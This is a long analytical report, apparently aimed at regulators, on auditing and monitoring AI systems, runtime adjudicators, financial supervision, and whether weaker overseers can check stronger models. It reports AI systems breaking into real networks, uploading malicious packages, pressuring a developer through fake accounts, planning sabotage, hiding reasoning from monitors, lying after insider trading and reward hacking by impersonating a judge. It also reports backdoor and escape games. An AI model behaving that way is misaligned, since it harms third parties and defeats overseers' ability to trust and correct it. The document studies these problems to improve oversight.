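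A model may also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In several security exercises, Anthropic's testing partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the models broke into real organizations' systems. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that in one of these cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. A model might not do this if it knew the targets were real, so a test can overstate the danger as well as understate it.

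### Finding what nobody anticipated

If people can't foresee what a model will do, they need a tester that finds behaviour they did not think to ask about. AI auditors have a mixed record of doing this.

Anthropic's 2025 conversation agent found what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" state, in which conversations with Claude 4 drift into mystical talk and expressions of gratitude. Probably nobody had instructed the agent to look for this. On AuditBench, one tool had the target model write messages in the role of the user. The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers wrote messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic", and when the auditor sent these back, the flattery appeared, so the auditor had found the trigger without any hint from a person.

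More often, auditors find the kinds of flaws that people tell them to look for. Petri starts from instructions written by people, and its default set focuses on opportunities for sabotage, so it is poorly suited to most of AuditBench's flaws. Slater and colleagues' auditors flagged far more cheating after reading a description of the kind to look for. Treutlein and colleagues later found that one of the models from the sabotage experiment completed the phrase "The next time I'm deployed" with a plan to insert vulnerabilities at Anthropic. Neither Petri nor the researcher had tried that prompt during the experiment.

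The four break-ins give a clearer example. In July, Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic discovered in August while assembling files for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as web addresses and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No human team could have read 9.2 million transcripts, but people had to decide which transcripts to search and what to search for.

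AISI made its discovery about Mythos 5 by accident while measuring the model's hacking skill. It had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Petri could have simulated this only if the auditor had thought to include such a developer in the scenario. AISI's test didn't require that foresight because the model could reach real people online, but the open internet is hardly an acceptable place to run such tests.

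AI auditors therefore use observation in place of some of the foresight that people are said to lack. A regulator doesn't have to predict behaviour that a test has already brought out. AI auditors can also search more widely if their designers allow for surprises. In the sabotage experiment, a general score for bizarre behaviour led the researcher to many of the incriminating transcripts, without anyone having to specify the kind of behaviour in advance. Monitoring after release is still needed for behaviour that the tests never provoke.

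### Independent auditors and government institutes

Most of these tools come from a company that also sells the models they test, but outsiders can use them. AISI used an early version of Petri to build some of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Independent researchers later used Petri in a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leading policy research at OpenAI, wants auditors to state how much confidence their audits justify. Its founding paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification that would hold even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. By this standard, a few days of testing with Petri belongs near the bottom, regardless of how many conversations it runs. Higher levels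 depend on access to a company's private information.

Outside testers also have to keep their questions secret. If they send the questions through a company's servers, the company can read them and train its next model to answer them well. MINT Research describes a pilot from August 2026 in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a sealed computing environment. Google could not see the questions, and AVERI could not see the model's parameters. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions. The protection was imperfect because some of Google's code was closed to inspection and Google's own services verified the environment. Nobody published a safety score. Illinois will require the largest developers to commission annual independent audits from 2028, so demand for such methods should grow.

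Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that auditors should examine the training as well as the finished model. It expects warning signs to appear partway through training but no longer be visible in the final version, which is the only one most auditors test. Behaviour can change a lot during training. In one of Apollo's scenarios, a late version of an experimental OpenAI model sided with whatever was grading it, against its developers' wishes, 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version.

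### How much a clean audit rules out

Suppose one new model in ten has a serious hidden flaw, and an auditor finds half of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a flaw is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, compared with 10% before. An auditor that found 95% of flaws would reduce the chance to about 0.6%, but only if it were equally good at finding every kind of flaw. If the flawed models are also the ones that recognize tests, a clean audit provides very little evidence about the cases that matter most.

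Anthropic relied partly on audits of this kind in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, which assessed the danger that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The company rated the risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Part of its argument is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the results of its alignment assessment. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

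METR carried out its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) in October, working only from the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese press that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can no longer veto their published risk analysis.

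METR's reviewers judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They relied less on alignment training or safeguards, and the models' capabilities are growing quickly.

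## AI that monitors and blocks actions as they happen

An audit before release covers only the situations the auditor sets up, so a regulator may also want to check what a system does in real use. A runtime monitor is an AI overseer that reads a system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, and can raise an alarm or block an action. A monitor that only raises alarms can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, as long as someone reviews the alarms soon enough. One that blocks actions has to judge each action before it happens, and every false alarm stops legitimate work. Mundie's trust adjudicator and the Etzionis' monitor program would both block actions.

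### How the trust adjudicator would work

In the remarks that MacFie transcribed, Mundie calls the adjudicator "essentially a wrapper around an existing AI". The wrapper is a separate program, and whatever the AI tries to send out has to pass through it. Suppose a French company's purchasing agent is about to order a drum of solvent:

1. The wrapper receives the agent's instructions and the order it is trying to send. Nothing has reached the supplier yet.
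2. The wrapper finds the rules of the country where the agent is operating. Mundie imagines "a giant curated wiki" with a page for each country, which that country's chosen representatives fill in.
3. If a written law covers the order, such as a licensing rule for certain chemicals, the wrapper applies it.
4. If no written law does, the wrapper relies on doxa, a Greek term for the beliefs that a community shares, such as the value of honesty and respect for human life.
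5. If the order passes, the wrapper signs it and the order goes out. Otherwise the wrapper withholds its signature and the order goes nowhere.

The signature would presumably be digital, a code that other computers can verify but not forge, so a supplier's software could reject any order without it. Friedman adds that the check would apply whether a person or a machine started the action. In *An Interview with Craig Mundie* (2025), Mundie also includes natural law (moral principles that supposedly hold everywhere) alongside written law and doxa.

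The adjudicator would itself be an AI. Mundie told Thoman that he sees ways to fine-tune versions of today's models, training them further for a narrow purpose, so that they protect civilization from actions another AI might logically choose. He also said that nobody has yet solved the question of trust.

The reliance on doxa has the least evidence behind it. About six months before Friedman's column appeared, Mundie and a few colleagues tried to teach a language model some basic moral reasoning by training it on 200 fables from two countries. Friedman compares this to teaching a young child who knows nothing of legal codes. He says he learned that lying was wrong from the story of George Washington and the cherry tree. Mundie told Friedman that the experiment was small but promising.

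The column gives no scores, so it is hard to tell how promising the method is. A convincing test would compare the model before and after training on the fables, because ordinary training data already includes many fables. It would also use situations unlike those in the stories. The story of a boy and a cherry tree gives little guidance to an agent deciding whether to raise a tenant's rent after a flood. Fables can also teach the wrong lesson. In Aesop's story of the fox and the crow, the fox gets the cheese by flattery and goes unpunished. And stories from two countries cannot show what people elsewhere believe.

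A model with excellent moral judgement might still make a poor monitor, because a monitor also has to recognize what an action will do. As Friedman describes it, the experiment did not involve blocking any actions.

### Where the design can fail

The wrapper decides from an input and an attempted output, which often don't show whether an action is lawful. Suppose an agent is about to send an employee's medical records to an outside address. This is fine if the employee asked for them to go to a new doctor, and a serious breach if not. The agent's instructions may include a claim that the employee agreed, but the wrapper can't tell whether it is true. Friedman's hypothetical Chinese-made artificial hip, which constantly adjusts a patient's movements, raises the same difficulty. Neither laws against theft and fraud nor doxa can help determine whether a particular adjustment will damage the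 joint, so the adjudicator would need to know a good deal of medicine.

Some offences consist of steps that are harmless one at a time. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and splitting up money to avoid the report is a crime. A criminal with $90,000 could make ten deposits of $9,000, each of which looks lawful. A wrapper that checks each deposit separately would sign all ten. One that stores the account's history could catch the pattern, but not if the criminal used ten agents at ten banks.

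Rules can also conflict, whoever enters them. Mundie would apply the rules of the country in which the AI is operating, but an agent may run on a server in one country, work for a company in a second and pay a supplier in a third. For example, EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba. An adjudicator would break the EU rule if it refused a payment because of the sanctions, and the US rule if it allowed the payment. Conflicts arise within a single jurisdiction too. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give the example of an EU bank that uses AI to score credit applications. The bank has to satisfy data protection law, the AI Act, equality law and several sets of financial rules, which they say place incompatible demands on the same system.

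Checking also takes time. A one-second delay while a language model judges an email hardly matters, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 metres in that second. BLOG@CACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* describes a messaging platform that sends two million messages a second across 47 markets. If each message took one second to check, two million checks would be running at any moment. The platform's engineer, Rahul Chandel, would instead write the rules into the software beforehand so it can apply them at full speed. A reader objected that this puts governance inside the system it is supposed to govern. Chandel replied that people would write the rules, and that the software would stop and pass complex cases to a human expert. His reply is reasonable, but it works only if the experts receive few enough cases to read them properly.

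All of this assumes that the system has a wrapper, but anyone who downloads an open model, whose parameters its developer has published, can run it without one. To address this, Friedman and Mundie propose that the United States and China create a zone of trusted AI and refuse to trade or connect with systems that don't comply. This could stop a rogue purchasing agent, since a supplier has to accept its order. It would not help when the output itself is dangerous, such as a recipe for poison, because a reader can follow it without a signature. In the podcast interview *Craig Mundie*, Faggella sums up the approach as "Industry First, Regulators Later". If industry goes first, many systems could be in use before any government required a wrapper.

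### The case for supervision in real time

Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and five student researchers looked at how AI agents fit into data protection law, the EU AI Act, and UK rules on online platforms and financial services. They think real-time supervision will be necessary, though they don't propose a universal wrapper.

They argue that regulators hold a company such as a bank responsible for its conduct because they assume its staff can foresee the risks, control them and explain what went wrong. When the bank uses an AI agent, its staff choose the goal but the agent chooses how to pursue it, so the staff may be unable to do any of the three. The agent can give a plausible account of its reasons, but that account may be false.

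Regulators today mostly supervise after the fact, by reviewing a company's own account and analysis of what happened. Reed and colleagues argue that this works badly for agents, because it is hard to tell from one breach whether the same agent will commit another. They want people to be able to observe the system while it runs, with immediate access to logs and test results, clear routes for raising a problem and possibly the authority to suspend the system. They think this is really only possible through automation, and conclude that supervisory AI systems will "almost certainly" do this monitoring.

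The case for automation is strong because nobody can read the logs of thousands of agents as they appear. But automation doesn't always require AI. For some jobs, a fixed limit on payment size would be faster and more reliable than a language model. Reed and colleagues also keep more of the existing system than their conclusion might suggest. They still consider required outcomes, official guidance and companies' own risk management suitable tools, and the real-time supervision they propose includes human reviewers.

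Reed and colleagues raise two difficulties that also apply to AI supervisors. Training may teach agents to get around monitoring that stands between them and their goal. Companies also have a reason not to monitor closely, because good records make it harder to claim that they didn't know about a problem. Reed and colleagues expect companies to prefer ignorance when the knowledge would come too late to prevent the harm but early enough to make them responsible for it. A regulator that wants real-time monitoring will therefore probably have to require it.

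### False alarms when violations are rare

A monitor can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. If agents take a million actions in a day and 100 of them break a rule, a monitor that catches 99% of violations will catch 99. If it also wrongly flags just 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, it will raise 9,999 false alarms. Only about one in a hundred of its roughly 10,100 alarms will be real.

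At five minutes per alarm, checking a day's alarms would take about 840 hours, the work of 105 people on eight-hour shifts. They would see about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and might well start to dismiss every alarm.

Most of the alarms are false because violations are rare. If 10,000 of the million actions were violations, the same monitor would catch 9,900 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so half its alarms would be real. To reach that proportion in the original example, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Runtime monitors are therefore much better suited to common offences than to rare ones such as sabotage.

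A second check can achieve this. Suppose another monitor, with the same accuracy, examines the same actions and makes its mistakes independently of the first. The result depends on whether both monitors have to object or only one:

| | Violations flagged (of 100) | Harmless actions flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two monitors, both must object | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
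| Two monitors, one objection is enough | 99.99 on average | 19,898 | 0.5% |

Requiring both monitors to object before blocking an action removes 99% of the false alarms but misses about one more violation a day. Two people could review the remaining 198 alarms in a day. If one objection is enough to block an action, almost no violation gets through, but there are twice as many false alarms as with a single monitor. That many false alarms might be acceptable for actions that could kill many people, but would make no sense for office email.

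The second check can also be slower and more expensive, because it only has to look at what the first one flagged. Say the first check costs a tenth of a cent per action and the second, which uses a stronger model and reads the whole history of the case, costs ten cents. Running the first check on all million actions costs $1,000, and running the second on the 10,100 flagged ones adds $1,010. Running the second check on every action would cost $100,000. The case history may matter more than the second opinion, since a monitor that has the employee's request for the medical records won't flag them.

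The figures in the table depend on the monitors making independent mistakes. Two monitors that tend to make the same mistakes would do worse. For example, if the second monitor repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 would remain instead of 100.

False alarms matter even more when the monitor blocks actions, because agents work in many steps. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate has a 63% chance of wrongly stopping an agent at least once during a job of 100 harmless steps (1 − 0.99^100). With a 0.01% false alarm rate, the chance is about 1%. A company would soon want to turn off a monitor that interrupted most of its agents' jobs.

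### How AI companies monitor their own agents

Leading AI companies now use AI to monitor their own agents. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's own models. It read an agent's actions and written reasoning, then sent suspicious cases to people. It reviewed each session after it had ended, so it could not block actions as they happened.

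Over tens of millions of sessions, the system raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, according to Tarre. Even if every one of those alerts was false, fewer than one session in 10,000 produced a false alarm of that severity, a rate at least a hundred times lower than the 1% in the example. This comparison leaves out minor alerts, and the number of alerts doesn't measure how many violations the monitor missed.

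Monitoring has expanded since then. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, says that the company monitors the full record of what Astra-class models do when used inside the company. It also added monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools, at "significant compute cost". By late October, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

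OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers of checks, starting with activation probes, which are small programs that check a model's internal activity for warning signs. A model then reviews behaviour, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and finally humans respond. It makes sense to put the probes first because they need little enough computing power to run on everything, unlike an investigating agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists monitoring as one of several protections, along with training, safeguards that block actions, and sandboxes, which are closed computing environments where a model can't reach outside systems.

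Outside reviewers who tested OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps in it.

OpenAI's results show why alert counts are hard to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. Better concealment could therefore explain part of the drop. However, OpenAI's other tests also found better behaviour, and the evasion occurred largely in tests that told the model to evade.

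### Trading halts after the flash crash

Stock exchanges have been blocking actions automatically for years, without AI. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell over 600 points in roughly five minutes before rebounding, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to 'Flash Crash'* (2012). The United States already had circuit breakers that stopped all trading after a large fall in the whole market, but this fall wasn't broad enough to trigger them. *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, a bulletin from the US securities regulator (SEC), explains that some exchanges halted or slowed trading in particular stocks while others kept trading them, sometimes at drastically lower prices. The exchanges later cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those just before the drop.

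The first fix, introduced in June 2010, required an exchange to pause trading in any S&P 500 stock it listed if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. All other US markets that traded the stock had to pause trading in it too. Previously, one exchange could stop trading in a stock while its competitors carried on.

In 2012 the regulator approved a replacement, which blocks individual trades outside a band around the recent price. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the limits as 5% for the largest stocks and 10% for most others, and both double at the beginning and end of the trading day. This is the closest thing to a trust adjudicator that already works at scale. The software checks each proposed trade against a rule and, without human approval, blocks any that break it.

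The rule works partly because the job is easy. The software only has to track a single number, the price, and doesn't need context such as why the price is falling. A false alarm usually delays a trade by only a few minutes. The rule also binds every US market, so a trader can't avoid it by going to another exchange. No one can promise that people won't avoid a wrapper by switching to an AI system without one.

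Even so, the rules needed fixing. Markets Media describes a later amendment to reduce repeated pauses in the same stock or fund and to standardize how exchanges reopen trading. People found these faults by continuing to watch how the halts worked, and could correct them without foreseeing the next crash.

### AI for financial supervisors

A price band can't catch a crime such as splitting deposits among ten banks, because the crime can't be detected from any single number. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a July 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), recommends giving the regulator AI tools to find patterns across companies that no individual company can see. Mills calls this an Agentic Supervisory Model and says it should support human supervision. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains that the FCA could use AI to authorize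 firms, supervise them and enforce its rules, with supervisory agents as part of the system. This is still a recommendation, and the FCA's board and executives will decide how to respond.

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, two economists who study financial crises, make a stronger case for giving the authorities AI. *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) starts with the choice that banks face after a shock. If a bank expects the trouble to pass, it does best to stay, and may even buy what others are selling in panic. If it expects a crisis, it does best to run, selling risky assets and hoarding cash before its rivals do, because the first to run gets the best prices and the last may go bankrupt. AI makes the decision faster, so a crisis that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Banks are also more likely to run together,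 because many will use similar AI from a few suppliers.

A committee of central bankers would probably meet too late. The expectation that it will be late also makes matters worse, because a bank's AI that sees an unprepared central bank has more reason to run in the first place. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore think that keeping a person in charge of each emergency decision could make crises more likely. They recommend three things:

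- The authorities should have AI of their own. They could train it by federated learning, in which each authority trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting parameters, so confidential records stay where they are.
- This AI should have direct links to the banks' AI systems, and ask them how they would react to a fall in the market or a change in the rules.
- Central banks should commit in advance to lend automatically when market indicators cross a set threshold, with conditions such as collateral to discourage recklessness.

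The direct links are doubtful because a bank's AI may not answer truthfully. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves cite an experiment in which a language model was told to maximize profits and obey securities law. It traded illegally on private information it received, then lied to its human overseers. A system like that could tell the central bank that it would stay and then run.

Automatic lending fits their argument better. People would calmly choose the threshold and conditions beforehand, and simple software could apply them in seconds, much as exchanges do with price bands. But Danielsson and Uthemann also propose a more ambitious version, in which the central bank's AI tests possible interventions during the crisis and carries out the best one, perhaps with a person watching. This is hard to reconcile with their view that AI is least reliable in unprecedented situations, and that every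 serious crisis is unprecedented because authorities have already guarded against the previous ones. They also expect AI to have no inherent advantage over human supervisors at preventing crises. If they are right, an AI that works out its response during a crisis would be acting when it is least reliable.

The evidence for all this is mostly theoretical. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model, which works out what banks would do if each responded sensibly to the others. Such a model can show that faster crises are possible, but not how likely they are.

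Something like Mundie's plan may nevertheless be tried first in finance. In *Trusted AI*, Pentland (2026) writes that the United States and China have agreed to develop a compatible architecture for trustworthy AI agents in trade and finance, and that he has joined a group of academics working out the details. He expects this to be easier than aligning AI with different cultures, because centuries of international practice have produced general agreement about how trade and finance should work. An adjudicator for payments could rely mostly on that agreement rather than on fables.

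## Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

A regulator that uses AI overseers has to choose how capable they should be. An overseer as capable as the newest system could probably follow what that system does, but it may be just as hard to trust. An older, weaker model has a longer record, and people understand its faults better, but a newer system may be able to fool it. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system that is better at the task than its supervisor.

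### Ashby's law of requisite variety

An old argument from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, seems to rule out the weaker overseer. The argument is the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby, one of the field's founders, published in 1956. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) explains the law using a system with ten states. The controller needs enough variety to respond appropriately to each state.

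Suppose a monitor watches an office agent that can go wrong in three ways, and the monitor can respond in three ways:

| Fault | Recall the payment | Reset the password | Restore the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays a fraudster | Fixed | Money lost | Money lost |
| Agent publishes a password | Account exposed | Fixed | Account exposed |
| Agent deletes customer files | Files lost | Files lost | Fixed |

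A monitor with all three responses can fix every fault. Without the response in the last column, it can't fix deleted files, however capable it is. Ashby's general result applies when, as here, a given response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. A regulator with *R* responses to *D* disturbances then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*. With 12 disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible, and probably only one of them is desirable.

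The scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam generalized Ashby's law from variety to complexity, so that a controller must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. If that were true of AI, a weaker overseer would have little chance. But Ashby's law is about the number of responses, not intelligence, and two disturbances need separate responses only if no single response deals with both. A monitor that can pause the agent before it acts prevents all three faults in the table with one response. The Etzionis' circuit breaker likewise has one response to thousands of possible electrical faults, and as *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* adds, a person can also trip it by hand.

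But cutting the power also turns off the freezer. A regulator who wants agents to be safe and to keep working needs finer responses, so the law constrains that regulator more. Organizations cope partly by working in layers, so that a bank's chief executive doesn't need a separate response to every customer. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes how the management theorist Stafford Beer used layers to reduce the variety that reaches managers and increase the variety of their responses.

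The law also has a practical implication for how often an overseer checks a system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies it to a fleet of agents that keep producing new behaviour but are checked only by a single, one-off audit. The paper presents this as an application of the law, not a proof. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts how often a controller can intervene as part of its variety, along with how much power it has and whether its decisions use that power.

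### What the overseer can see

Ashby also distinguished regulators that sense only the result of a disturbance, which can succeed only partly, from those that sense the disturbance itself, which could in principle be perfect. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this idea on language models that judge other models' answers.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system had retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When also given the passages, the same judge identified a price range per square foot in one of them.

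Kumar and colleagues compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On a benchmark of factual claims, where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, so the worst judge with the source beat the best judge without it. In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% of the errors it found with the full text.

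Feedback from a judge that couldn't see the task made a system's work worse. The system met 84% of its instructions at first, but only 70% after revising on the judge's advice. When the researchers just told it to revise, it met 87%.

These results favour giving a moderately capable overseer good access over giving a highly capable one a summary. They support Ashby's theory less strongly, because most of the numerical predictions the researchers derived from it failed. The judged systems were also making ordinary mistakes, whereas a deceptive system might tamper with the source text too.

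### Checking an answer and finding one

On many tasks, a weaker overseer can reject a wrong answer to a problem it could never have solved, because checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, finding the two prime factors of 1,022,117 by hand takes a while, but checking that they are 1,009 and 1,013 takes one multiplication.

The advantage depends on what the overseer has to establish. It is easy to confirm a bug in a program once somebody has pointed to it, but confirming that the program has no hidden bugs means checking all of it. Mathematics can also be hard to check. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked a judge whether a solution's final answer was right. They point out that the answer may be correct even when the judge finds a mistake in the reasoning, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem itself.

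### Four oversight games

Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much a difference in ability matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games against each other. One side, called the Guard, is the overseer, and the other, called Houdini, tries to defeat it.

| Game | What the Guard must do | What the Houdini must do | Estimated oversight success at a 400-point gap |
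|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the player who is secretly eliminating them | Stay hidden until the villagers have lost their majority | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct answer after two models have argued | Argue persuasively for an assigned answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognize a sabotaged program | Make a program fail on one chosen input but pass its normal tests | 10.0% |
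| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | Gain people's trust and escape within five simulated months | 9.4% |

The games use Elo ratings, as in chess. In each game, a model has one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. The gap in the table, however, is in general ability. Engels and colleagues took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and measured how it translates into skill at each game. They expect skill to stay flat while a player is too weak to win at all, like a toddler at chess, then to rise in a straight line, and finally to level off as play nears perfection, since two perfect players of a game like noughts and crosses always draw.

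The rising part differed a lot between games. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, they improved at both roles, but faster as villagers. Backdoor Code was the worrying case because the Houdini's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's rose very little. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but those backdoors were no harder to detect than the working ones from weaker models.

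The low success rates in the table are rough estimates. The tested models spanned only 274 points of general ability, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated. The 51.7% for Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and they misbehaved only because a prompt told them to. In Wargames, a third model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. It often introduced the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate, so the game was not a realistic test of security.

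### Chains of overseers

A regulator could divide a large gap in ability between the overseer and the system into smaller steps. People start with a weak model they trust. It checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the newest system. Every check has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. More steps make each check easier but add opportunities to fail.

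Whether the chain helps depends on which side the game favours when both players are equally capable. The table applies the Elo formula to each check in two invented cases. In both, a single check would work 9% of the time, and each extra point of general ability raises either side's rating in the game by one point.

| Number of checks | Fair game, 400-point gap | Game that favours the overseer by 800 points, 1,200-point gap |
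|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 80% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 83% |

The chain lowers the chance of success in the fair game, but in the favourable game it turns near-certain failure into probable success, across a gap three times as large. It is therefore better to make the game favour the overseer before lengthening the chain, for instance by giving the overseer the complete logs and the source material.

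The success rates for the four real games assume the best number of checks. That number grew with the gap for Mafia, Debate and Wargames. For Backdoor Code, two checks were best over a middle range of gaps and one was best beyond it. Even with the best number of checks, success generally fell as the system at the end of the chain became stronger.

The calculation also assumes that a model that passes its check will oversee the next one faithfully. If a deceptive model passes, it will be the one checking the next model, and the remaining checks will provide very little protection. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that errors at different steps may depend on each other in ways their mathematical model leaves out.

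Even a fairly reliable chain would have to work again for each new generation of AI. Suppose it has a 10% chance of failing at each generation, and a failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after *k* generations is 0.9^*k*, which falls below one half at the seventh generation. With a new generation every four months, that takes a little over two years. For comparison, US nuclear regulators aim for less than one damaged reactor core in 10,000 years of operation.

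### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People could also use the weak model to train the strong one rather than to check it, which might produce an overseer that is both capable and trustworthy. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea by training a GPT-4-level model only on the answers of a GPT-2-level model, including its mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts that the strong model made up a substantial part of the difference in performance between the two, even though its training rewarded it for agreeing with the weak model.

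*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, because the two know different things. The teacher's answers show the student what the task is, and the student adds knowledge that the teacher lacks. If the same student would have reached 80% by learning from perfectly correct answers, it has recovered (75 − 70)/(80 − 70), or half, of the gap. However, *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that excessive optimization can make the student rely too heavily on its teacher's faulty answers.

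AI has since become good at improving the method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, using two small open models as teacher and student. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. But when Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

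The result is striking for automated research, but a regulator should be cautious about what it means for oversight. The researchers could score the agents' methods only because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a system that knows more than they do won't have. The student also had no reason to deceive anyone. A strong model that hid its aims might learn from a weak teacher which bad behaviour the teacher misses.

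### Debate before a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using a second strong system to help the weak overseer. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which one is right. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them. The proposal works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

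Early experiments had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may partly explain why. In the paper's version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, another agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. This helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models, where judges accepted between 7 and 10 percentage points fewer bad solutions than when they heard only the proposer.

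The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the other two pairings, judges did much less of their own checking after receiving a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a regulator could test for both conditions before relying on a judge. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough.

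#### Debate during training

A judge that does well on a fixed set of answers may fail when a model trains against it. The model is rewarded whenever the judge approves, so it can learn to win approval without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker Gemini as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write passages that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, it did so about 90% of the time. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the model's accuracy fell while its reward rose.

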